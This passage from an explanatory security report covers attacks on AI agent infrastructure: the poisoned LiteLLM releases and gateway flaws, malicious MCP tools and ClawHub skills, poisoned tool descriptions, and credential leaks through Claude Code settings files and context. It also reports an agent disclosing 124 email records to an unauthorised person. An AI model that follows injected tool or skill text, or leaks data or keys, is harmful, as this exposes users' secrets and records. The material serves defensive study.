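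Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after publication. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, and the bad Docker images were gone by 14:20. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, citing the security company Wiz. That count probably includes many automated installs. Unlike the March attack, this one affected the official Docker images, including the one labelled "latest". It did not affect paying customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

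On October 21 LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Early reports in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator repeated this explanation, but LiteLLM withdrew it two days later and attributed the attack to the leaked master key. Its warning about logs still holds. The company had seen Claude Code place a user's GitHub token in the body of a reply, so a gateway that records replies may be storing such tokens.

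The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud credentials, saved browser logins and the sign-in files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also targeted the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, relying on the first public report, says the malware copied this table. Researchers at the security company Socket, however, said the code was meant to copy the table but did not prove that it had succeeded against any particular gateway. The attacker certainly stole other credentials. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, Wiz saw the attacker testing whether stolen AWS keys gave access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock.

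### What the signature on the bad release proved

LiteLLM writes in *What we are changing after October 21* (2026) that its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid.

A valid signature on a LiteLLM package shows that somebody who controlled the signing key signed exactly those bytes, but users also want to know that the package was built from the source code LiteLLM's engineers reviewed. In October the attacker substituted different source code, and the release process built and signed a package from it. That package passed the signature check even though it differed from the one the reviewed code would have produced.

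The signature did prove that nobody had altered the package after LiteLLM's process signed it. Dholakia and Jaff had set out to provide that protection in March, when they listed the dangers as stolen registry credentials, tampered copies on a registry, and version labels moved after a release. A signature remains a good defence against these because they all come after the signing step, but the October attacker acted before it. Signed Docker images would not have helped the March victims either, because they had installed the package from PyPI. Trusted Publishing would have helped them by leaving no stored token to steal.

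Comparing the published package with its source would have revealed the malware in the October release, because the official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub contained none. LiteLLM made this comparison for 20 earlier versions after the March attack. Few users will do this by hand before every upgrade, but a registry or a company's build system could automate it.

A signature check also depends on where the user gets the public key. LiteLLM's instructions in spring offered two ways to fetch it from the company's GitHub repository, either by an identifier that nobody can alter or by a release label. The company recommended the identifier because the label's security depended on GitHub's protection rules. The October attacker had an owner's power to override such rules, so the advice proved sound.

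LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and has signed releases without a stored key since November 15. Instead, the signing tool issues a short-lived certificate to the release process. According to the instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) for December 4, users check that the certificate names the right repository, file and branch. Thieves no longer have a long-lived key to copy. However, this change alone would probably not have stopped the October attack, because an intruder who can rewrite the named file on the named branch gets a genuine certificate for whatever the altered process produces.

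### Attacks on gateways already in use

Attackers can also break into a gateway that a company installed from a clean release. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow deployment and a Kestra deployment. RAGFlow lets models answer questions from a company's documents, and Kestra runs automated workflows. The attackers got in by different routes but wanted much the same things in each case: credentials, lasting access, and computing power they could turn into money. Three cases can't show how common such intrusions are, but they show that gateways attract ordinary criminals as well as researchers.

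Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests. Of these, 2,704 tried to make the gateway send its key to the attacker by misusing the function with which administrators test the connection to a provider. Another 16 tried to obtain credentials from the cloud platform hosting the gateway, and one tried to add a new model. The 2,704 requests all carried the same false browser description, and the typical address sent exactly 159 of them on a single day. This implies about 17 addresses, which fits Zenity's view that one automated tool sent the requests. The figures count attempts and do not measure how many real gateways leaked a key.

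LiteLLM's notices and research by the security company Check Point, which ITPro reports, describe several flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 2026.

| Flaw | Who could use it | What it offered | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) | Anyone with an account, even a read-only one | Administrator functions, files on the server, running code | 1.83.0 (LiteLLM) or 1.83.9 (Check Point) |
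| Redirected requests (CVE-2026-59823) | Anyone with an account | Provider keys, sent to the attacker's server | 1.83.9 |
| Command injection through tool-server setup (CVE-2026-30623) | Anyone with a valid gateway key | Running commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| Database injection in the key check (CVE-2026-42208) | Probably anyone who could reach the gateway | Commands to the gateway's database | 1.83.7 |
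| Sign-in bypass (CVE-2026-35030) | Outsiders, if an optional sign-in method was on | Access without a valid login | 1.83.0 |
| Forged address header (CVE-2026-48710) | Outsiders, under three specific conditions | Management functions | 1.84.0 |

LiteLLM stresses that outsiders could not use the flaws that require an account. That is less reassuring for a gateway than for most software, because a gateway gives a key to every employee, application and agent that uses it, and an attacker who steals even the least important key can use it to begin an attack. Check Point therefore advises companies to test whether limited roles actually restrict users, and to look for copies of LiteLLM embedded in other products, which may be running without the security team's knowledge.

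In *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's researchers went from a low-privilege account to administrator rights and to running their own code on the server. They wanted to know whether an attacker could hijack the model's reply directly instead of persuading the model by prompt injection. Because an administrator decides which address each model name leads to, an intruder with administrator rights can send an agent's requests to another server, read them there, and return tool calls that no model produced. The provider would notice only a drop in traffic. The intruder has all the powers of a hostile router, and the company's own staff have been told to trust the address.

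Publishing a security fix also reveals the flaw, and LiteLLM fears that attackers' AI agents can turn the fix into an attack before users have upgraded. On November 12 it opened a private registry that will deliver fixes for the most severe flaws to the organisations that use it before LiteLLM announces them. This gives those organisations more time to upgrade, but everyone else runs a vulnerable gateway for longer without knowing it, and someone may still work out the flaw by comparing the private release with the public one.

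### Whether to keep a central gateway

A gateway lets a company see in one log which team sent what to which model, set budgets, and cancel a departing employee's access in one place. It also lets the company switch providers when one is having problems. Tech Trenches counts four incidents of elevated errors at Anthropic in under two days in October 2026. In the same article, it argues that companies should keep their gateways despite the October attack, but acknowledges that the gateway itself can be the source of a breach.

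A gateway also helps security teams after a theft because it has a list of the keys they need to replace, whereas keys scattered across 50 applications are often not listed anywhere. The list helps only if someone replaces the keys. LiteLLM had a list in May but left its most important key in use.

A gateway is also a shared point of failure, even without an attacker. For six days in July, a LiteLLM change disrupted prompt caching for Claude Code users on one Amazon route. LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold while every reply still looked correct. An intruder who altered replies without being noticed would have reached the same teams.

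A company that keeps its gateway can lower both g and the damage from a break-in. PyPI and the Docker registries removed the malicious releases within about five and a half hours in March and under three hours in October, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for LiteLLM's own dependencies after the March attack. However, a company that delays every release by a week also gets security fixes a week late. It makes sense to delay routine releases but install urgent fixes quickly, after checking that the published package matches its source.

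A gateway also needs few outgoing connections, mainly to the model providers and its own database. In both attacks the malware sent what it had stolen to an address that resembled LiteLLM's, so a firewall that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked the transfer from a gateway. It would not have protected developers' laptops and build machines, which need to reach much more of the internet.

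Finally, a company can run several smaller gateways, each with its own provider keys and administrators. If 50 applications are split evenly over five gateways, one break-in exposes ten applications instead of 50, as long as the gateways don't share a master key. All five would still run the same software, so a malicious release could reach them on the same day unless the company upgrades them at different times.

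A well-run gateway seems worth the risk for a company with many applications, because the company would otherwise probably have dozens of poorly tracked provider keys. A single developer who uses one provider gains little from a gateway and has to monitor another supplier's releases and flaws.

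## Tool servers, skills and packages as intermediaries

An agent that connects directly to its model provider still depends on the people who supply its tools. A remote tool server receives only the calls to its own tools, far less than a router does. But any tool server supplies text that the model reads, and a server on the user's machine also runs code with the agent's permissions.

### Arguments, descriptions and code

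A tool server that fetches logs for the developer with the failing build receives only the arguments of each call, perhaps the project's name and a build number. It receives the developer's request or the earlier conversation only if the model copies them into the arguments. *MalTool* points out that a tool installed on the user's machine still inherits the agent's access to files. Those files include the agent's memory, its reference documents and its keys, which many agents keep unencrypted in a settings file.

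An attacker who supplies a tool can put malicious code in it, so that the tool works as advertised but also does something else, such as sending a file to a stranger. A careful reader of the source code might find the extra lines, but the user of a remote server can't see its source code.

A poisoned description is a prompt injection in the text that describes a tool to the model. It can take effect even if the tool's code is harmless and never runs, because the model still reads the description. *MalTool* reviews earlier attacks that used such text to make a model choose the attacker's tool over legitimate ones the user had also installed. A poisoned description fails if the model ignores it, whereas malicious code can do harm without the model's involvement once the agent has called the tool.

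A tool can also change after the user has approved it. A package changes through a new version, but a remote server's operator can replace the code or the description at any time without issuing a new version number. The user's approval is tied to the tool's name, so the agent continues to trust the tool after it changes.

### A mail tool that copied its users' mail

In September 2025, Koi Security disclosed a tool that had turned malicious in this way. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a service that delivers mail for other companies' software. In version 1.0.16, the package's developer added a single line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The mail still arrived, recipients could not see the extra address, and the agent had no reason to report a problem. Koi's technology chief, Idan Dardikman, called it the first malicious MCP server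 found in real use.

Postmark had not published the package. According to the company, someone used its name and built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions were released over about two days, and users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's track record.

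The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. Dardikman's widely repeated estimate that 300 organisations were affected, losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, is based on assumptions rather than a count of victims. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), Dardikman assumed 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each organisation.

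The developer did not have to break into anything, because users had given the tool permission to send mail on their behalf.

### Malicious tools for a few cents each

*MalTool* (February 2026) tested how cheaply an attacker could produce such tools and how well existing scanners would find them. The researchers defined 13 harmful behaviours, such as stealing a file, deleting records and encrypting the agent's data. For each behaviour they had a coding model write a tool, ran it in an isolated environment to check that the harm occurred, and rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. The average cost of a working tool ranged from 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

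Each of the commercial models produced all 13 kinds despite its safety training. Current models may refuse more often, but the method worked just as well with small open-weight models that had their safety training removed, so refusals would only inconvenience an attacker.

The researchers then ran six scanners on 1,300 of these tools, 100 for each behaviour, and on 1,147 real projects they assumed were harmless. The table shows how many malicious tools each scanner missed and how many harmless projects it flagged, with counts calculated from the published rates.

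| Scanner | Missed: data theft and misuse of keys (of 500) | Missed: tampering, deletion and planted programs (of 400) | Missed: disruption (of 400) | Harmless projects flagged (of 1,147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 500 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 500 | 399 | 385 | 198 |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 329 | 388 | 393 | 414 |
| Tencent A.I.G | 210 | 221 | 337 | 432 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 209 | 298 | 400 | 7 |
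| Bandit | 219 | 97 | 219 | 720 |
| Any of the six | 84 | 63 | 185 | 753 |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed every malicious tool, probably because those programs mainly look for known malware. Bandit missed the fewest malicious tools overall but flagged 63% of the harmless projects, too many for users to tolerate.

Cisco's scanner scores poorly overall, but it is the most useful of the six for detecting tools that send data out, misuse a key online or download a program. It missed only 20 of 400 such tools and flagged seven harmless projects. It did worse when the researchers hid the same code inside real tools, missing between 14% and 52% across these behaviours.

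The disruption column somewhat exaggerates the danger because it includes heavy processor use for more than five seconds, which many legitimate programs also do. All the malicious tools were synthetic, so the table shows how scanners would perform against an attacker who used this method, not against the tools criminals publish today.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals have so far used a cruder method, persuading users to install malware themselves. At the beginning of February 2026, Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the main public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. It found 341 malicious skills (11.9%), 335 of them from a single campaign. These posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video downloaders and similar tools, and their polished documentation told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was actually malware. On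 Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys.

Three of the other six used a similar trick, with a fake program called AuthTool as the bait. The remaining three were more like the tools in *MalTool*, because the harmful code was in the skill itself. Two were search tools for a betting market, and hidden among their hundreds of lines of working code was a command that gave the attacker control of the machine. The third posed as a weather tool and sent off the file where the agent keeps its credentials.

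Estimates of how many skills were malicious differ widely:

- By February 16 Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or under 8%.
- *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count of at least 1,184 by February 5. Twelve accounts had published them, and one account was responsible for 677.
- Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17% for the skills it analysed from the first weeks.
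- *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites the ToxicSkills study, which found 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or 1.9%.

The percentage of malicious skills found in an audit mostly reflects how active a few attackers were in a given week. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi Security's first audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Publishing was easy, requiring only a skill file and an account more than a week old. These percentages also count listings rather than installations, so they don't give the chance that a particular user installed a malicious skill.

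*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. It concludes that most are conventional malware packaged as skills. A few use attacks that only make sense against an agent, such as rewriting the description of the agent's identity and goals.

Packaging text as a skill matters because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it, whereas it should treat a web page as information. Unit 42 notes that nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already signed in to.

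### Skills that load other skills

A skill can include instructions for the agent to load a second skill, which may include instructions to install a package or contact a tool server. Whoever installs the first skill takes on the risks of the later skills, packages and servers, often without seeing their names.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how common dependencies are in agent skills. They downloaded 1,434,046 skills through SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files on GitHub, and built a program that finds dependencies in each skill's text and scripts and follows them from skill to skill. On 500 hand-labelled skills, 92% of the dependencies the program reported were real, and it found 98% of the real ones.

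About 36.6% of the skills had direct dependencies: 22.3% depended on an outside service, 15.5% on a package and 8.9% on another skill. Only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies, so a reviewer usually has to find them by reading the instructions. Among skills with dependencies, 22.4% acquired packages only through other skills. In an extreme example, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names no packages, but the three skills it names bring in 1,754. Most skills are much simpler, and the median skill inherits only half as many dependencies as it names.

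Jia and colleagues then looked for connections to skills that other researchers had already reported as malicious. They found 194 connected skills, about one in 7,400 of those studied, and 26 of the 194 (13.4%) were connected only through a dependency. One sentence in the paper applies the 13.4% to all skills, which would mean about 190,000, but the paper's own counts show that it is a share of the 194.

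Hidden dependencies are far more common for ordinary packages. Of 3,413 skills that load axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, 3,345 do so only through another skill. These skills are not infected, but attackers have compromised axios before, and many install instructions don't specify a version, so the user gets whatever version the registry serves that day.

Removing a bad skill from a registry doesn't remove its copies. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the skills from the ClawHavoc campaign, in somebody else's repository, where other skills could still load it. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp.

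### What an honest tool server can infer

A tool server can learn a good deal without breaking any rules. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, studied a "semi-honest" server, one that carries out every call correctly but keeps records and tries to work out what the user wants. It never receives the user's request. For each call it has the tool's documentation Doc(T), the call with its arguments T(p), and the result R. IntentMiner passes these to a language model F, which guesses the aim of each call separately and then combines the guesses:

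I_i = F(Doc(T_i), T_i(p_i), R_i), and I = F(I_1, …, I_n).

In one example, a user asks for a diet plan and mentions high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The agent calls a recipe tool and passes all three conditions as arguments. IntentMiner infers from these arguments that the user wants to manage the conditions through diet.

The researchers tested the method on ToolACE, a collection of machine-generated conversations, of which 1,043 contain requests for tool calls. Three other language models judged whether each guess matched the user's real request. The abstract's figure of over 85% is for Gemini 2.5, the best of the six models tested. The other five scored between 73% (Qwen3) and 84% (GPT-4.1). Leaving out the documentation, the arguments or the results lowered the score by 14% to 22%.

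The diet example requires little inference because the agent sent the diagnosis itself. Much of what the study measures is therefore how freely agents fill in arguments, and an agent that sent only "low salt, no red meat" would have revealed less. The result is also limited because language models did the judging, few of the conversations are sensitive (only 204 of ToolACE's 11,300 contain the word "health"), and the setup assumes that a single server receives all the calls. A user whose tools come from several companies would reveal only part of this information to each, unless the companies shared their data.

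Yao and colleagues suggest three defences but test none of them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it is slow and would not suit a tool that has to pass a readable request to someone else. A trusted relay could hide which user made a call, but it would add another intermediary. The agent could also send decoy calls, which would cost money and might have side effects.

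### A valid signature on a leaking tool

Publishers increasingly sign their tools, but a valid signature does not make the code harmless, as LiteLLM's October release showed. The publisher may also be dishonest or may have included a poisoned dependency. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built harmful signed tools of this kind and tested how much other protections add.

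Their main example is a tool that extracts text from scanned documents using an outside service. A local tool server typically runs as one process for the whole session, so it can keep data from earlier calls. In the first call, the agent gives the tool a salary sheet, which the service must not receive. In the third, it gives the tool an invoice, which the service is allowed to receive, and the hidden routine attaches the stored salary sheet to that request. The signature is valid and the destination is on the approved list.

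Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program that limits which files and internet addresses a tool can use, did not stop this leak in any of its seven configurations. Its stronger configurations blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address. The program controls where a tool may send data but does not check which data a permitted request contains.

The researchers' own method, germline execution, controls what the tool has in memory. The owner of the data gives each document x a set of labels ℓ(x), such as "finance", and gives each destination d a set of labels c(d) that it may receive. For a call with documents X, the destination's view is

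V(d) = {x in X : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)}.

The system starts the tool once, in a process that never receives any user data. For each call, it makes a temporary copy of that process for each group of recipients with the same permissions, and gives the copy only the documents that group is allowed to see. The copies have no network access. A separate program, the broker, sends each copy's requests only to destinations in that copy's group. The system discards the copies after the call. In the example, the copy that contacts the text-extraction service never receives the salary sheet, so the hidden routine cannot attach it.

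The researchers ran 51 attacks three times each and counted the runs in which planted data reached a recipient that should not have received it.

| Protection | Runs with a leak (of 153) |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 |
| The same, plus approved addresses and files and labels on the tool's replies | 51 |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 |
| One clean copy per call, holding all of the call's documents | 9 |
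| Germline execution, with a separate copy for each view | 0 |

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the percentages would differ for other attackers. The zero result is more robust than the other numbers because it also follows from a proof. The proof holds for any hidden code, as long as the copies are isolated and the starting process contains no user data.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, whereas starting a new process for each call took 2 to 28 times as long. Each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers worked without modification, but their median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Few users would notice the delay next to the time a model takes to answer. Labelling is probably the larger burden, because somebody has to decide what each document is and who may receive it.

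Germline execution cannot copy a tool that runs on somebody else's server, so it must treat the tool's reply as if it might contain anything the tool was ever allowed to receive. In one test, this blocked three harmless public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one. The system also does not check whether the user wanted a request. Aun and colleagues give the example of a delete command, which contains no secret. Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because Postmark was allowed to receive the emails and the extra recipient was another field in a permitted request.

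### Vetting, pinning and separate containers

A registry can inspect tools before it distributes them. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) warns that a model asked to install a skill may make up a name, which an attacker can register in advance. ClawHub replied to the researchers in May 2026 that owning the name is not enough, because the malicious skill must still pass its checks. It described these as automated security reviews, file scans and a block on downloading releases it finds malicious, and added that it was considering reserving high-risk names.

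The results in *MalTool* suggest that scanning a tool's code catches some harmful behaviours but misses others, and raises many false alarms. Scanners that read only code also miss a skill whose harm lies in its instructions, so *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) argues that a review must also consider what a skill is meant to do and what authority it uses. Running a tool before release can miss harmful code too, because the code can stay inactive during the test. Aun and colleagues tested both methods on their 52 malicious releases. A code scan flagged only one after they had disguised the code, and a trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28.

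Vetting works better against attackers who reuse the same method. A registry that held for human review every skill whose instructions require a program from elsewhere would have stopped about 86% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. This would also delay some legitimate skills, and attackers would eventually change their method.

Version pinning means installing one exact version and changing it only on purpose. It protects against a tool that changes after approval. A user who pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would never have run the line that copied the mail, and pinning would also have protected people from the poisoned LiteLLM packages. But someone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and pinned that would have kept the backdoor. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody upgrades.

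A name and version number are not enough to identify a skill. Only 20.1% of the skills that Jia and colleagues collected state a version, and 58.7% share their name with at least one other skill, nearly always with different contents. They advise developers to keep a lockfile, which records the exact version, repository and path of everything a skill loads. Adding a hash of each file would make the record stronger. Pinning only the top-level skill does little if the skills it depends on install the newest version of whatever they need.

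Nobody can pin the code on a remote tool server, but the agent can store a hash of each tool's description and schema when the user approves them and ask for approval again if either changes. This would catch a description poisoned after approval but not a change in what the server does with the arguments.

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. Running each local tool server in a separate container keeps a malicious server away from the agent's settings file, the source code and the memory of other tools. This prevents most file theft. Aun and colleagues ran 15 tests in which a tool simply stole files. Files leaked in all 15 when a signature was the only defense, and in none when the tool could open only approved files and addresses.

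Containers do not protect the data that a tool legitimately receives. The postmark-mcp package needed the text of the emails and a connection to Postmark, so it could still have copied the emails from inside a container. To detect this, the user would have had to check the recipients outside the tool, for instance in the mail service's records. Any key inside the container is also exposed, though some designs keep keys out of tool servers.

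A container also does not block malicious text. A poisoned description reaches the model as part of the tool's normal output, and the model may then misuse another tool that has more access. A container around a tool does not isolate a skill's instructions either, because the agent itself follows them. Isolating them would require running the whole agent in a container, with only the files and accounts the task needs.

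## What a key grants and where it is exposed

A container keeps a tool from accessing other programs' keys, but the tool can still access any key it needs for its own work. What a thief can do with such a key depends on how the service that issued it limited its use.

### Four properties of a credential

A credential, such as an API key, an access token or a password, is anything a program presents to a service to show that it may do something. Its value to a thief depends on who can use it, what it permits, which services accept it and how long it works.

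Binding determines who can use a key. Anyone with a copy of a bearer credential can use it, while a bound credential also requires a second secret that stays with the rightful holder. In its explainer on the LiteLLM attack, Okta recommends a binding scheme called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) for agents. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and the identity provider ties the token to the public key. With every request, the agent sends a statement that names the address it is calling and is signed with the private key. Someone who copies the token out of a log cannot produce that statement, so the service refuses the request. DPoP gives less protection if the thief can run code on the agent's machine, where the private key may also be within reach.

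Scope is the set of actions and resources that the credential permits, such as reading one repository or deleting all of them. Audience is the set of services that accept it. A token whose audience is the team's code host does not work at the package registry. A reused password has a wider audience than anyone intended. Lifetime is how long the credential works.

A service should therefore carry out an action only if

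the caller proves it is the holder, action ∈ scope, service ∈ audience, and time < expiry.

With a bearer credential, anyone with a copy passes the first test, so only the other three limit a thief.

### Owning, using and seeing a key

The owner of a key is the party that is responsible for the account and can cancel the key. A party uses the key if it gets a service to act on the key's authority, and sees the key if it can obtain the string in readable form. Anyone who sees a bearer key can use it, but a party can also use a key without seeing it, as an employee does with the provider key when sending requests through a company gateway.

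A leak at Elon Musk's company xAI shows why it matters whether an alert about an exposed key reaches the key's user or its owner. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), an employee put a key into public code on GitHub. It gave access to at least 60 private or custom models, some of them apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for keys, alerted the employee on March 2, 2025. The key still worked when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team 59 days later, on April 30.

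Agents usually combine the three roles. A coding agent runs under the developer's account, so it can read the developer's keys as well as use them. The table lists the credentials the agent might have access to while it repairs the build, assuming the team also runs test servers in the cloud and publishes its own package.

| Credential | What it permits | Who accepts it | Usual lifetime | Who sees it in normal operation |
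|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Model calls billed to an account | Model provider | Until somebody cancels it | The provider, and either the developer's machine or, with a router, the router's operator |
| Router key | Model calls billed to the developer's balance | Router | Until somebody cancels it | The developer's machine and the router's operator |
| Repository token | Reading and changing code, often in every repository the developer can reach | Code host | Hours to indefinite | The developer's machine and the code host |
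| Cloud identity | Whatever the team allowed, such as starting test servers | Cloud platform | Hours if temporary, indefinite if a fixed key | Programs on the machine that uses it, and the platform |
| Package token | Publishing new versions of the team's package | Package registry | Minutes if issued for one release, otherwise indefinite | Every build step that shares its environment, and the registry |

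If any of these keys enters the conversation, the model provider and every router on the route see it too.

The repair needs only a model or router key, plus the repository token if the agent publishes the result. Installing lodash requires no package token, because anyone can download a public package. The job doesn't need the cloud identity or the package token, but an agent running under the developer's account can often reach them. A thief who takes over the agent gets everything it can reach, however small the task.

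### Environment variables and files

When one program starts another, it normally passes on its environment variables. If the agent's environment contains a cloud key and the agent runs npm, then npm and any installation script inherit that key. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes a large-scale example. The archive from the March attack contained 433,909 files, and screenshots from it show cloud keys, Slack secrets and AI provider keys that the malware captured while builds were running. Among other remedies, Dholakia and Jaff planned to put fewer secrets in environment variables in LiteLLM's own build system.

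*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on exposed credentials among nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit on March 11, 2026 found 12 keys in one machine's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and AWS credentials for Amazon Bedrock. On that machine and a second one, any program could read the configuration file that held all of the agent's credentials. A third machine's start-up file exported a Bedrock key. The remaining six had no findings above low severity.

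The results come from one company, and the paper reports no theft. The company had introduced a hardened machine image with tighter permissions on credential files on February 16, but the audit still found open credential files more than three weeks later. Either those machines had missed the change or somebody had since undone it.

The company fixed the four serious findings the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files, keeping backups, and letting only the owning account read the configuration files. The backups presumably still contained the keys, and Maiti's account of the repair does not mention replacing the keys. Restricting a file to its owner also does not stop a hijacked agent, or a malicious package the agent installs, from reading it, because both run as the owner.

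The auditor was itself an AI agent and had remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access made it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company limited what the auditor could change and kept a log that the auditor couldn't edit.

Agents also write keys into files where developers don't expect to find them. Claude Code asks before it runs most commands, and a developer can answer "don't ask again". iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Claude Code then saved the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one real secret. More than a third of the 1,379 different secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets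 still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

Claude Code tells Git, the program that tracks code changes, to ignore the file. That instruction stays on one machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project on other machines. According to Cybernews' *Thousands of secrets are slipping into GitHub through AI coding agents*, Claude had co-authored the commit in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, which suggests the agent often helped publish the secret. Apiiro also found secrets in saved conversations, agents' memory files and handoff notes.

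Scanners that search code for secrets catch only some of these. Of the 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but neither flagged 215 (19%). A password typed into a command can look like any other word, whereas an AWS key has a recognisable format.

### A settings file that redirected the key

A project file can expose a developer's key even when the key is not in the file. Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder so that a team can share them, including the address it sends model requests to. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, found that Claude Code applied this setting and began sending requests before developers had answered whether they trusted the project. Every request carried the developer's full Anthropic key, so anyone who could place a settings file in a project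 could collect the keys of people who merely opened the project. Encryption did not protect the keys, because the connection ended at the attacker's server.

The researchers demonstrated this with their own key and reported no victims. They notified Anthropic on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed the flaw two months later. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. Check Point published the details on February 25, 2026.

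A stolen Anthropic key could expose a team's files as well as run up a large bill. Anthropic groups keys into workspaces, and files in a workspace belong to the whole workspace rather than to one key. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way around the rule that stops people from downloading uploaded files, so a thief with one developer's key could read files that colleagues had uploaded. The thief could also delete files or add new ones. Many key owners probably did not realise that a key gave this much access.

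Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer has accepted the project, but the fix does not restrict the key to Anthropic's address. Backslash Security points out that the environment in which Claude Code starts can also set the address, that the output never shows which server responded, and that there is no second prompt to confirm the destination. A developer who accepts a malicious project, or whose environment someone has altered, could apparently still send a key to an attacker.

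A key's audience limits where the key works, but not where a program sends it. Binding would have helped here, because under DPoP each signed statement names the address the agent is calling, so a statement naming the attacker's server would not work at the real one. The LiteLLM flaw that let users redirect the gateway's requests exposed provider keys in the same way.

### The model's context

A secret can reach the model without anyone intending to send it. For example, a failing program may print its settings, including the database password, into the build log that the agent reads. This tool output then becomes part of the conversation. Kim and colleagues list such output, along with logging, among the ways agents leak sensitive data.

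Suppose a password appears in a tool's output on turn 5 of a 30-turn session. Because the agent resends its history, the next 25 requests all contain the password. If the requests pass through two routers, the routers and the model provider each receive 25 copies, and any of the three companies may store them. In Liu and colleagues' survey, some routers either misused planted AWS keys or passed them to somebody who did.

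Developers sometimes try to protect a secret by telling the model never to reveal it. This doesn't hide the secret from the provider or the routers, because the request that carries the instruction also carries the secret. The instruction affects only what the model writes afterwards, and it competes with everything else in the context, including any text an attacker has planted. The attacker may not have to ask for the secret explicitly, since a request to run a command that includes it could be enough. The instruction also can't simply forbid the key from appearing in the model's output, because the model has to use the key to do its job.

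The healthcare company gave all nine agents written rules, such as treating tool output as untrusted and asking the user when in doubt. Maiti calls these rules the most brittle of the company's four layers of defence, because they depend on the model following them, while the other layers work whatever the model decides. Maiti also cites a two-week experiment with OpenClaw agents in which one agent disclosed 124 email records to a person who had no right to them. A key in the same context would have had no better protection than those records.

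Better training does lower the risk of a single attempt. But if a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

An attacker who plants text in many public projects can make that many attempts cheaply.

### Logs and gateway databases

In 2026, LiteLLM reported two ways its gateway's logs could collect keys. The first was the March bug, which copied request headers, where a caller normally puts its key, from a company's content filter into the logs. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the bug to code that prepared the filter's answer for logging without removing data that LiteLLM keeps only for use during the call.

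LiteLLM does not know how long the problem lasted. It says the bug did not let callers bypass the sign-in check. However, the logged keys were readable, so anyone who found one could sign in as its holder.

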